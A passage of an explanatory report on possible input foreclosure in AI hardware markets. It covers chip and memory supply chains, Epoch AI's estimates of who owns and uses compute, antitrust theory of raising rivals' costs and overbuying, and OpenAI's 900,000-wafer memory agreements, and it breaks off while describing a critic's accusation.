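# Input Foreclosure in AI Hardware Markets and Decentralized Access to Models

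## AI hardware, who owns it and what foreclosure means

AI models run on specialized hardware: processors built for large-scale parallel arithmetic, fast memory placed beside them, and the data centers that house and power both. People in the field call this hardware's computing capacity "compute", whether it is used to train a model or to run it for users. A handful of firms supply each part, and a slightly larger group owns most of the finished machines.

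Input foreclosure means denying rivals an input they need, or supplying it only on worse terms. A cloud company that also develops its own AI models could refuse to rent chips to a competing developer, or charge it more than other customers. A large buyer could also foreclose rivals by buying so much memory that little is left for competitors. Firms, critics and regulators disagree about whether anyone in AI is doing this. The answer matters to governments that want to oversee AI, people who want to run models outside the large companies, and outside researchers who need compute to test AI systems for safety.

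### From the wafer to the model

Production starts with silicon wafers, thin discs on which machines print circuits. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, finds no commercial alternative, because the other two big lithography firms, Nikon and Canon, have not got EUV to work. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs, makes the processor part of almost all AI chips. It has a little over 60% of contract chip manufacturing and about 90% of the most advanced kind. A new factory for the most advanced chips takes years to build.

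Samsung, SK hynix and Micron own their factories and make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers, phones and servers. They measure capacity in wafer starts, the number of silicon wafers entering production. The same companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in layers and placed beside an AI chip. Ordinary DRAM is close to a commodity, with common standards and volatile prices. HBM is less so because buyers such as Nvidia order custom versions. Jackson and Hogg put SK hynix's share of HBM at over half.

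New HBM capacity is slow to arrive. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it, reported in May that all three makers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Memory has also become the main cost of an AI chip, and Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

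TSMC joins memory to processor in a step called advanced packaging. Its method, CoWoS, sets the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries short, dense connections between them. Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025, but it then loosened and memory became the main constraint. Industry estimates that Epoch AI collected put TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, roughly a fivefold rise.

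Four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. These shares are inferred from revenue and chip specifications, but the gap is too wide for the imprecision to matter much. An AI chip designer that needs more processor wafers can outbid a phone maker for them. But HBM has hardly any buyers outside AI, so a designer that needs more of it has to outbid another AI chip designer or wait for new production lines.

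The finished product is an accelerator chip. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common, and most of the rest are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium, and chips from AMD and Huawei. New designs appear every year or two, and a chip already in production ships about 16 weeks after TSMC starts on its processor. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts Nvidia's share at about half of the units sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Jackson and Hogg cite an estimate of over 80%, but it covers only GPUs and so excludes Google's and Amazon's own chips. Nvidia's CUDA software, which most AI programmers write for, makes switching to other chips harder than the hardware alone would.

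Data centers take years to build and connect to power, but filling them with hardware is quicker. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold over 60% of the world's cloud market. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda specialize in renting out AI compute. Renting is the fastest way to get compute, but it only moves existing chips from one user to another. When supply is tight, rental prices rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) noted in May that the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

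Model developers are at the end of the chain. OpenAI, Anthropic and others keep their best models on servers they control and sell access to them. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026. Decentralized model access is the ability to run capable models on one's own or independently rented hardware without the developer's permission. It requires a published model and a machine with enough memory to hold it, so a memory shortage matters even to people who will never buy an AI accelerator.

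### Who owns the chips

The best public figures on ownership come from Epoch AI, which counts compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A recent Google TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of these TPUs count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

On that measure, five hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data-center owners, here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, about a quarter of the world total, mainly because of its own TPUs.

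The 71% is an estimate, because nobody publishes a register of chip owners. Epoch AI converts chip vendors' reported revenue into numbers of chips. It then divides Nvidia's chips among buyers using analysts' estimates and Nvidia's statements that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, and checks the result against each buyer's capital spending. It assigns all of Google's and Amazon's in-house chips to Google and Amazon, which is a large part of why the five firms' share of compute is so much higher than their share of Nvidia's sales. Finally, it runs simulations over the uncertain inputs to produce a median and a range.

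The method covers chips from only five designers and puts a large minority of the total in a category called "Other". It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, not the tenant's, and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5% of the total to Chinese owners, but a later estimate from customs records, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China.

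The unit measures arithmetic speed but not memory, which is an important limitation here because two chips with the same rated speed and very different amounts of HBM count as equal. Epoch AI has since built an index that includes memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on this index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

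It is hard to tell whether the 71% has risen or fallen in 2026. In June, the five firms were on course to spend about $770 billion on capital projects this year, and shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mostly from customers outside the five, and some TPUs were due to go straight to outside buyers such as Anthropic.

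### Who uses them

Owning a chip and using it are separate things. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, and Anthropic uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, therefore estimates use separately, for the five developers with the most compute:

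| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five estimates vary in reliability. OpenAI disclosed its data-center power, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A second calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bills gave nearly the same result. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a competitor's guess, from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that the memo is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reported cloud spending, which was only about 42% of OpenAI's that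 year. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither parent company discloses how it splits its chips between its AI lab and other uses.

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip vendors had sold roughly 20 million by the same date, but some were not yet running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used a little under 40% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and the developers used about half. Their share was therefore probably less than half, but this depends on how long installation takes.

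The rest of the compute has other uses. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and much of the remainder ranks search results, videos and advertisements. Meta's recommendation systems used perhaps half of its chips in mid-2025. Smaller developers, companies that host open-weight models, and projects in image generation, biology and robotics also use a good deal.

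Leading AI developers' share of the world's compute could rise quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026 and that its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The computing power of all AI chips sold is growing about 2.5 times a year. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, two developers that held 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total would hold 40% after two and a half years.

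### Strategic and incidental concentration

Concentration is strategic when it is profitable partly because it weakens rivals, and incidental when it would arise from scale, demand and scarce capacity even if no one gained from rivals' losses. Either kind can produce a share of 71% or 90%, so we can't infer from these percentages alone why the market is concentrated.

A high share of purchases can be misleading evidence of foreclosure, as the HBM figures show. In the second half of 2025, the four American designers bought nearly all of the supply. Their share had risen because new American export controls shut out Chinese customers and because the designers were moving to chips that use more memory. Chinese customers had been major buyers in 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December. In packaging, the four firms' share fell from nearly everything to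 between 80% and 85% after TSMC expanded.

A company can own most of the chips and still supply its rivals. Google rents compute to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's own. But foreclosure also includes supplying a rival on worse terms, and ownership figures don't show the terms of supply.

Jackson and Hogg do not treat concentration as a problem in itself. High profits may reward research that cost billions, and the prospect of them attracts further investment. Huge fixed costs and long construction times would leave few firms at several of these steps even if they all behaved well. Jackson and Hogg worry that a firm that has won its market may later find it cheaper to protect its position than to keep improving its product. It might, for instance, offer rebates that keep customers from buying elsewhere or acquire small, inventive competitors.

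A buyer with a low share may still be trying to foreclose rivals. When every supplier has sold out, each unit that one buyer takes is a unit that someone else must wait for, so even a fairly modest purchase can hurt rivals badly. The harm looks the same whether the buyer wanted it or simply needed the memory. What the buyer does with the memory is better evidence of its intent than its share, and so is whether the purchase would have been profitable even if it had not hurt rivals.

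## When it pays a firm to raise its rivals' input costs

A company that buys up an input to raise its rivals' costs also raises its own. If its purchases push up the price of memory, for example, it pays the higher price on whatever it still has to buy, and it may end up with more than it can use. The strategy is profitable only if the company earns more from its rivals' higher costs than it spends on causing them. In *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1986) worked out when this happens.

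### The condition for a profit

Their model has one large firm and a group of small rivals that sell the same product. No rival is big enough to affect the market price, so each takes the price as given and produces until another unit would cost more than it sells for. The large firm has some way of raising the price of an input. The symbols are:

- p is the price of the product, and D(p) is the quantity that customers buy at that price.
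- α is the price of the input. (In the general model it can be anything that raises costs across an industry, such as a regulation.)
- x is the large firm's output, and C(x, α) is the total cost of producing it.
- S(p, α) is the rivals' combined output, which rises with p and falls with α.

The large firm sells whatever customers want beyond what the rivals supply:

x = D(p) − S(p, α)

Suppose that α rises a little and the large firm keeps its output the same. Some of the rivals' output no longer covers its cost, so they cut back. Customers now want more than the firms are selling, and p rises until the gap closes. It closes partly because customers buy less and partly because the higher price brings back some of the rivals' output. For each dollar added to α, the price of the product rises by

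S_α / (D_p − S_p)

Here S_α is the change in the rivals' output for each dollar added to α. D_p is the change in customers' purchases for each dollar added to p, and S_p is the change in the rivals' output for each dollar added to p. S_α and D_p are negative and S_p is positive, so the fraction is positive.

The large firm's profit is its output multiplied by the gap between the price and its average cost. With output fixed, profit rises if the price goes up by more than average cost does. Each dollar added to α raises the firm's total cost by C_α, and so its average cost by C_α / x. Raising the input price therefore pays if

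S_α / (D_p − S_p) > C_α / x

The condition is sufficient because the firm can always leave its output unchanged. If raising its rivals' costs would be profitable at that output, choosing a better output can only increase the gain.

The left side is large when rivals depend heavily on the input, when customers keep buying at a higher price, and when rivals can't easily expand as the price rises. The right side is small when the input hardly affects the large firm's own costs.

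A firm that uses as much of the input as its rivals do, and pays the same price for it, usually loses when that price rises. Its average cost rises by the full increase, while the price of its product rises by less because customers cut back. So the large firm usually needs some advantage over its rivals. It may use less of the input. Salop and Scheffman mention a coal case in which a large producer allegedly encouraged the miners' union to push up wages. If that producer relied more on machines and its small competitors more on labor, the same wage rise would cost the competitors more per ton. Or the firm may make a share β of the input itself, so that its average cost rises by only (1 − β) for each dollar added to the input's price α. Buying that share under a fixed-price contract has the same effect.

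A firm can profit from raising its rivals' costs even if no rival goes out of business. Rivals with higher costs produce less and charge more at once, so the large firm can profit straight away too. It doesn't even need the power to move the product's price by changing its own output, because its rivals' cutback raises the price. Traditional predatory pricing, by contrast, requires a firm to sell at a loss until its competitors give up, and then raise prices to recover the money. The firm must be able to fund those losses and make a threat that competitors believe.

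Salop and Scheffman left out rivals' possible responses, such as signing contracts of their own, and acknowledged that such responses can limit the strategy. Their basic model also assumes that the large firm can raise the input's price without spending anything, but a firm that has to buy extra units to raise the price must pay for them.

### An invented example

Suppose a firm sells 100 units of a product, each of which needs one unit of memory. It buys 80 units of memory under a fixed-price contract and the other 20 on the open market. If the market price rises from $2 to $4, the firm pays $40 more for those 20 units, so its average cost rises by $0.40. Its rivals buy all their memory on the open market, so their average cost rises by $2.

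Suppose each $1 increase in the price of the product leads customers to buy 15 fewer units and rivals to supply 15 more, and each $1 increase in the price of memory leads rivals to supply 15 fewer. The formula then gives 15/30, so the price of the product rises by 50 cents for each $1 increase in the price of memory, or by $1 when memory rises by $2. The firm takes in $100 more and spends $40 more, a gain of $60. Its rivals collect $1 more on each unit but pay $2 more to make it. Together they sell 15 fewer units, but they are not forced to close.

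Whether the price rise pays depends on how much of its memory the firm has under contract. If the firm bought all its memory on the open market, a $1 price rise would add $200 to its costs and leave it $100 worse off. With 50 units under contract, it would break even.

So far the firm has done nothing to raise the price of memory. Suppose instead that it caused the increase by buying memory it doesn't need. If nobody can make more memory for now, it has to buy 15 extra units, the same number its rivals give up. At $4 each, they cost $60, which cancels its gain if it throws them away. If it can sell them later for $2 each, it keeps $30 of the gain, less the cost of storage.

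The firm could also use the 15 units to make more of its own product. It would then make 15 more units and its rivals 15 fewer, so total output and the product's price would stay the same. Memory would rise to $3 rather than $4. The firm would pay $45 for the extra memory and $20 more for the 20 units it already buys on the open market, so it would gain if the 15 extra sales brought in more than $65 after its other costs. To an outsider, this would look much like an ordinary company gaining market share.

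A competitor may also keep the product's price from rising. If a rival has locked in enough memory at the old price to serve the customers that others lose, the firm can't charge more. It then loses $40 before buying any surplus units.

The firm in the example would gain the same $60 if memory became expensive for reasons it had nothing to do with, such as a surge in orders for AI chips. A company with good contracts profits from a shortage whether or not it caused the shortage, so its profits alone don't show foreclosure.

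### What an overbuyer hopes to gain

A firm overbuys an input when it buys more than it would want if its purchases did not hurt rivals. In *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers*, Salop (2005) separated the main forms of overbuying by where the buyer expects to profit.

In predatory overbuying, the buyer expects to profit in the market for the input. It bids the price up until competing buyers close or permanently shrink, then buys less itself, and the price falls because few others are bidding. Economists call this power to push down the price of an input monopsony. Salop's example is a large meat packer that buys more cattle than it needs at the auctions where smaller packers bid. It turns the extra cattle into beef, so shoppers pay less for a while. Shoppers may never pay more if beef from other regions later keeps the price down, but the packer still profits because it later buys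 cattle for less.

In raising-rivals'-costs overbuying, the buyer expects to profit by charging its own customers more. A large meatpacker bids up the price of cattle, smaller packers charge more for beef because their costs rise, and the large packer then charges more too. Shoppers lose from the start. The Salop-Scheffman condition describes this strategy.

Naked overbuying means buying an input only to keep it from rivals, without using it. It makes no sense as a route to monopsony, since a firm gains nothing from low prices for an input it doesn't use. It can still be profitable if it shrinks rivals' output, as Salop and Scheffman showed with an algebraic example. A version with simple numbers has a large firm that makes its product for $1 a unit without the input. Its rivals need one unit of the input for each unit they make, and only five units of the input exist. At a price of P dollars,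 customers buy 20 − P units, and the rivals' supply equals P minus the price of the input. The large firm does best at a price of $8, where it sells seven units, its rivals sell five, and it earns $49. If it now buys two units of the input at $5 each and discards them, its rivals can make only three units. The large firm sells nine at the same $8 and earns $63, or $53 after paying for the discarded units. Customers pay the same price as before, and the purchase is profitable only because it takes sales from rivals.

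Salop uses a separate term, warehousing, for a firm that uses some of the input it buys and disposes of the rest. Warehousing is harder to judge, because a buyer that expects a shortage may sensibly stock up and later find it bought too much. These distinctions apply most obviously to OpenAI's 900,000-wafer memory agreements.

A firm could try to raise a rival's costs without buying anything, by bidding up the price at an auction and letting the rival win. But it might win by mistake and have to pay.

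### How to tell it from ordinary buying

Salop proposed that courts examine an accusation of overbuying in four steps and condemn the buyer only if the evidence satisfies all of them. Salop (2006), in *Anticompetitive Overbuying*, a presentation to Federal Trade Commission hearings, compared how each step applies to the two main strategies:

| Step | Predatory overbuying | Raising-rivals'-costs overbuying |
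|---|---|---|
| Inflated purchases by a buyer with market power | The buyer must also have bought so much that its product sold below cost | No proof of selling below cost |
| Harm to competitors | Competing buyers close or permanently cut capacity | Rivals' costs rise |
| Gain in market power | The buyer can push down the input's price and recover its losses | The buyer can raise the price of its product |
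| Harm to consumers | Later losses outweigh the earlier benefit of lower prices | Higher prices outweigh any benefits from the purchases |

The consumer step distinguishes harm to competitors from harm to competition, since a more efficient firm also harms its competitors but benefits customers. Salop would relax this step only for naked overbuying, where a court could presume consumer harm unless the buyer had a legitimate reason for its purchases.

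The first step is the hardest to apply. A firm may buy more because demand for its product is growing, because it has switched to a process that uses more of the input, because it is holding stock against a shortage, or because it overestimated its sales. New competition for the input can also raise both the price and the firm's purchases. The firm's purchases should therefore be compared with what it would have bought at that time if hurting rivals had brought it no benefit. Salop warned against comparing them only with what it bought before, for the same reasons.

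One way to make this comparison is to ask whether the firm gave up profit that it could recover only by weakening competition. Salop accepted such a sacrifice as evidence but rejected it as the whole test. A firm that raises its rivals' costs may never have a period of lower profits, because it can raise its own prices as soon as their costs rise. An innocent firm may appear to sacrifice profit if an investigator compares its purchases with those it made before a new competitor arrived.

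When Salop published the 2005 article, he disclosed that he was consulting for Weyerhaeuser, an American timber company accused of overbuying. His four steps would have made it harder to win against Weyerhaeuser. But he also argued for an easier standard of proof for raising-rivals'-costs overbuying than for predatory overbuying. An economist he criticized in the article had been an expert witness against Weyerhaeuser, so neither side was disinterested.

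### The Weyerhaeuser standard

By 2001, Weyerhaeuser's mills were buying about 65% of the red alder logs for sale in the Pacific Northwest. Between 1998 and 2001 the price of logs rose while the price of finished lumber fell. Logs could make up three-quarters of a mill's costs, and a competitor, Ross-Simmons, lost money and shut down in May 2001. It sued, claiming that Weyerhaeuser had overpaid for logs to ruin it. The judge told the jury it could find against Weyerhaeuser if the company had bought more logs than it needed, or paid more than necessary, to keep Ross-Simmons from getting logs at a fair price. The jury awarded $26 million, which the law tripled to about $79 million.

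In *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co., Inc.* (2007), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a verdict against a firm accused of predatory bidding. It held that a plaintiff must prove that the bidding raised the cost of the accused firm's product above the revenue from selling it, and that the firm had a dangerous probability of recovering its losses through monopsony power. The Court took this test from its earlier rulings on predatory pricing and applied it to both overbidding and overbuying, since both raise the input's price.

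The Court's main concern was that bidding more for an input is how companies normally compete for it. It listed many of the same innocent reasons for bidding high as Salop, and it feared that a loose standard would discourage companies from bidding. Weyerhaeuser had spent more than $75 million on its mills and was getting more lumber out of each log, while Ross-Simmons appeared to have invested little. Alderman and Blair (2022), in *Predation by the Dominant Buyer*, showed that when logs are scarce, a mill that gets more value from each log can outbid a weaker competitor for every log without overbuying. An outsider sees only the price and the quantity, which may look the same whether or not the mill is overbuying.

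Alderman and Blair also calculated how little predatory overbuying might earn. Suppose a buyer loses $2 million a year for five years to drive out a competitor, then gains $2 million a year for the next ten. At a 10% interest rate, the losses have a present value of about $7.58 million and the gains about $7.63 million. After 15 years, the buyer is ahead by $49,000 in present value, assuming nobody buys the closed mill and reopens it.

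The ruling applies less clearly to overbuying meant to raise rivals' costs. The Court noted that a firm might recover its losses by charging customers more if its competitors for the input also compete for its customers, but that this did not appear to be the situation before it. Salop reported that Weyerhaeuser sold only about 3% of the hardwood lumber in its market, too little to push up the price. The opinion therefore leaves room to argue over whether the below-cost requirement applies when a firm gains by charging customers more.

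If the below-cost requirement does apply, some profitable foreclosure would be lawful. The hypothetical firm with 80 units of memory under contract takes in $100 more and spends $40 more, so if it was selling above cost before, its margin over cost grows. Even if it discards 15 units, its profit only falls back to its old level. Salop opposed the requirement for this strategy because it would let harmful cases through. The Court considered the opposite risk, of condemning harmless conduct, but in a case where customers had not paid more for lumber.

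A much older case, the American government's 1937 suit against the aluminum company Alcoa, also included a claim of overbuying. The government alleged that Alcoa had overbought bauxite, the ore that aluminum comes from, to make it more expensive for rivals. Salop reported this only as an allegation, but used bauxite to illustrate the advantage of a firm that makes part of its own input. A producer that mined half of the bauxite it needed would bear only half of its rivals' cost increase. Alcoa lost on appeal in 1945, and the federal trial court in Manhattan (S.D.N.Y.) later summarized the grounds. They included a monopoly in aluminum ingot (*United States v. Aluminum Company of America*, S.D.N.Y. 1957) and an unlawful price squeeze in aluminum sheet (*United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, S.D.N.Y. 1950). A price squeeze leaves competitors too little room between what they pay for an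 input and what they can charge for the product. Alcoa both sold ingot and competed with the companies that rolled it into sheet.

### Why the owner of an input might restrict it

A firm that already owns an input, such as a cloud company that owns its chips, can shut rivals out without buying anything. Rey and Tirole's *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2006) analyzes bottlenecks, their term for inputs that competitors need and can't cheaply duplicate.

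From the late 1970s, Chicago school scholars such as Robert Bork and Richard Posner argued that the owner of an input would gain nothing by refusing to sell it, because the final product yields only one monopoly profit and the owner can collect all of it through the price of the input. Competition among its customers may even help the owner if some of them have lower costs or offer something different.

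Rey and Tirole answer that the owner may be unable to collect that profit, because it can't convince any customer that it won't sell too much to the others. Suppose the input costs the owner $2 a unit, two manufacturers use one unit of it to make each unit of the product, and the product's price is $14 minus $1 for each unit sold. The industry can earn at most $36, by selling six units at $8 each. The owner would like to sell each manufacturer three units for $24 and keep the entire profit.

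But once one manufacturer has paid for three units, the owner and the other manufacturer maximize their joint profit if the other manufacturer buys 4.5 units. The price then falls to $6.50, and the first manufacturer has paid $24 for goods now worth $19.50. A manufacturer that foresees this won't pay $24. If the contracts are secret and each manufacturer expects the owner to make the best deal it can with the other, each buys four units, the price is $6, and the owner earns $32. With five manufacturers, by the same reasoning, the owner earns only $20.

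The owner can get back to $36 by dealing with one manufacturer exclusively, or by buying one and cutting off the other. Foreclosure then protects the owner's existing monopoly power over the input rather than extending it into a new market. This is a motive that the Chicago argument leaves out, and it can be stronger when the owner has many competing customers.

Rey and Tirole showed that when a worse substitute exists, an input owner with its own manufacturing arm will often sell competitors a limited amount instead of nothing, because they would otherwise buy the substitute. A firm can therefore foreclose rivals while still supplying them, and economists have since modeled a cloud company that sells competing AI developers a degraded service. A law that makes the owner offer everyone the same price may restore the monopoly it was meant to weaken, because it stops the owner from secretly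 selling more to one customer at a discount.

### Ability, incentive and effect

When a supplier and a customer want to merge, competition authorities, including the European Commission, commonly ask whether the merged firm would be able to foreclose its rivals, whether it would have an incentive to do so, and how foreclosure would affect competition and prices.

The Salop-Scheffman condition is about incentive. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, instead proposed asking whether the firm's conduct unavoidably and significantly raises its competitors' costs, and then whether those higher costs let the firm raise its own price above the competitive level. "Unavoidably" matters because a rival that can switch suppliers at no extra cost has lost nothing. They expected few accusations to pass both parts.

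The hypothetical firm's ability to raise its rivals' costs depends on whether 15 units of memory are enough to raise the price from $2 to $4. They wouldn't be if memory makers had spare capacity, because a small price increase would lead them to produce more. The firm's incentive depends on the contract for 80 units and on what happens to the surplus. The effect is that customers pay an extra $1, unless a competitor with cheap memory prevents the increase.

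A firm may be able to raise its rivals' input costs but have no incentive to do so. A car maker that doubled the price of spark plugs for everyone would raise its rivals' costs, but car prices would hardly change because spark plugs are such a small part of the cost of a car. Another firm may have the incentive but lack the ability because, although it is the dominant seller of its product, buyers from unrelated industries take most of the input and it buys too little to move the price.

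### The reply that it seldom works

Skeptics in the Chicago tradition doubt that the necessary conditions occur together outside economists' models. In *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, a 1990 article for the magazine *Regulation*, Boudreaux argued that sellers of an input have no reason to help one buyer corner the market. They do better by telling their other customers about the plan, so that those customers bid too. If one buyer offers suppliers $50 a unit not to sell to its rivals, the rivals can offer $51 for a promise not to sell to that buyer, and so on. The owners of the input end up with the gains, and even a buyer that drove out all its rivals would have paid so much that it earned only an ordinary profit.

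Krattenmaker and Salop had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that rivals may be unable to match the foreclosing firm's bids, because that firm is bidding for the chance to overcharge customers while its rivals are bidding only to keep their ordinary profits. The customers have the most to lose but are too scattered to help the rivals pay. Boudreaux replied that this comparison applies only once a firm has a monopoly over the input. Before then, several suppliers are selling and all the buyers can compete for each contract.

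The two sides also disagree about what happens if the rivals bid successfully. Krattenmaker and Salop argued that the extra money the rivals pay raises their costs, which is what the foreclosing firm wanted. Boudreaux answered that the foreclosing firm would be paying extra too, and asked how it could avoid this.

The contract in the invented example is one way to avoid it, but it only moves Boudreaux's question back to the day the firm signed. Memory makers that knew the price was going to $4 would not have sold 80 units at $2. If they had charged 75 cents more per unit, the firm would have paid an extra $60 and gained nothing. The strategy therefore depends on suppliers and rivals not realizing what the purchases will do to the price. Boudreaux thought such ignorance was unlikely to last. His objection is strongest when everyone can see the purchases coming and supply contracts come up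 for bidding often. It is weaker when a buyer signs large contracts quickly and in confidence, and new supply takes years to build, as it does for memory, because rivals can then bid only for what is left.

In a separate objection, the Supreme Court cited its earlier view that firms rarely try predatory pricing and succeed at it even more rarely. It reasoned that predatory bidding must be rare too, because a sensible company seldom accepts a certain loss now for an uncertain gain later. This is a good argument against predatory overbuying, but a weaker one against overbuying to raise rivals' costs, where the gain can arrive at the same time as the expense. The argument also rests on what sensible companies would do, not on a count of how many have tried.

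### A checklist for the cases

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about each case of alleged foreclosure in AI hardware.

- **Does the firm control enough of the input?** It may do so as a buyer or as an owner. What matters is how far its decisions move the price or the supply available to others, and a buyer's share of purchases is only a rough guide. The answer depends heavily on how fast suppliers can expand.
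- **What alternatives do rivals have?** They may have a substitute, a production line of their own, or contracts that they signed before the price went up. Rivals that knew about the deal and were free to bid against it are in a better position than those that learned of it afterward.
- **What profit did the firm give up?** A purchase or a refusal to sell that would have made money even if rivals had been unaffected is weak evidence of a strategy. A loss that only weaker rivals could repay is much stronger. The absence of a loss doesn't clear the firm, because it can collect higher prices at once.
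- **What did the firm do with what it bought?** It may have put the input to work, stored it, resold it or thrown it away. Unused supply is the most suspicious, but a stockpile may have been a reasonable precaution when the firm bought it.
- **What happened to the prices that the firm charges its own customers?** The relevant comparison is with the prices they would have paid without the conduct. If those prices didn't rise, raising-rivals'-costs overbuying has probably not hurt customers so far, though the firm may have taken sales from its rivals.
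- **Does an innocent explanation fit equally well?** Growing demand, a new product that needs more memory, fear of a shortage and an overoptimistic forecast can each lead a firm to buy a great deal at a high price. Where one of these accounts for the same facts, the facts don't show that the firm was trying to foreclose anyone.

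## OpenAI's 900,000-wafer memory agreements

On October 1, 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent in Seoul with Samsung and SK Group, which includes SK hynix. The letters concerned memory for Stargate, the $500 billion data-center program OpenAI runs with Oracle and SoftBank. A letter of intent sets out what companies hope to agree on later and normally does not oblige anyone to buy or sell.

OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix planned to expand production of advanced memory, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month at an accelerated capacity rollout". The announcement contains no price, delivery date or purchase quantity for OpenAI. Much of it concerns data centers that the companies might build in South Korea.

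SK Group and Samsung described the figure of 900,000 wafers a month differently. SK Group (2025) presented it as the most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that OpenAI might need, and left supply volumes to later talks. Samsung (2025) presented it as OpenAI's projected demand for memory in general, and pledged to help meet it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it overall demand and hoped to get "a significant portion" of it from the two companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Surges Over 8%*.

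Kim Yong-beom, an adviser to South Korea's president, told reporters that OpenAI wanted to order 900,000 wafers in 2029, according to the Reuters account in Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix set to supply chips to OpenAI's Stargate project* (2025). Kim probably meant 900,000 a month, the rate OpenAI hoped to reach by then, since the companies all used a monthly figure. Taken literally, his statement would mean only 75,000 a month.

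The cost also suggests that the 900,000-wafer figure is a distant goal. AJP's *Chipmaking Team Korea joins OpenAI's $500 Billion AI initiative* valued the supply at up to $6 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent a little over $3 billion a month on all its computing in the third quarter of 2026.

### Where the 40% comes from

Most later accounts repeat a calculation from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*. According to the research firm TechInsights, DRAM makers had capacity to start about 2.07 million wafers a month in 2024, and analysts expected that to grow 8.7% in 2025, to about 2.25 million. 900,000 wafers a month is 40% of the 2025 figure.

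This compares a rate OpenAI might want years later with 2025 factory capacity. If DRAM capacity kept growing by 8.7% a year, it would reach about 3.14 million wafers a month in 2029, and the share would fall to 29%.

Other counts use Samsung and SK Hynix's own capacity as the denominator. DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix* reports Korean industry estimates of that capacity, and Burch's (2026) *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, an analysis for the venture investor Contrary, gives higher estimates for early 2026.

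| Compared with | Wafers a month | 900,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| World DRAM capacity, 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | 2.25 million | 40% |
| World DRAM capacity, 2029, at 8.7% growth a year | 3.14 million | 29% |
| Samsung and SK hynix, 2025 (DIGITIMES) | 1.10–1.15 million | 78–82% |
| Samsung and SK hynix, February 2026 (Burch) | 1.3 million | 69% |
| World HBM capacity, 2025 (SK Group) | under 450,000 | over 200% |

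None of these percentages measures OpenAI's purchases. OpenAI could not have taken four-fifths of the two makers' output, or twice the world's HBM, in 2025, and one Korean industry source read the number as an outlook for the next five to ten years.

### The accusation

In late November 2025, Tom, the host of the hardware channel Moore's Law Is Dead (unrelated to Tom's Hardware), criticized OpenAI in *Sam Altman's Dirty DRAM Deal*. Tom argued that OpenAI had cornered 40% of the world's DRAM by dealing with both makers at once, and that neither knew how large the other's deal was or how soon it would be signed. If they had known, they would probably have asked for better terms or sold less.

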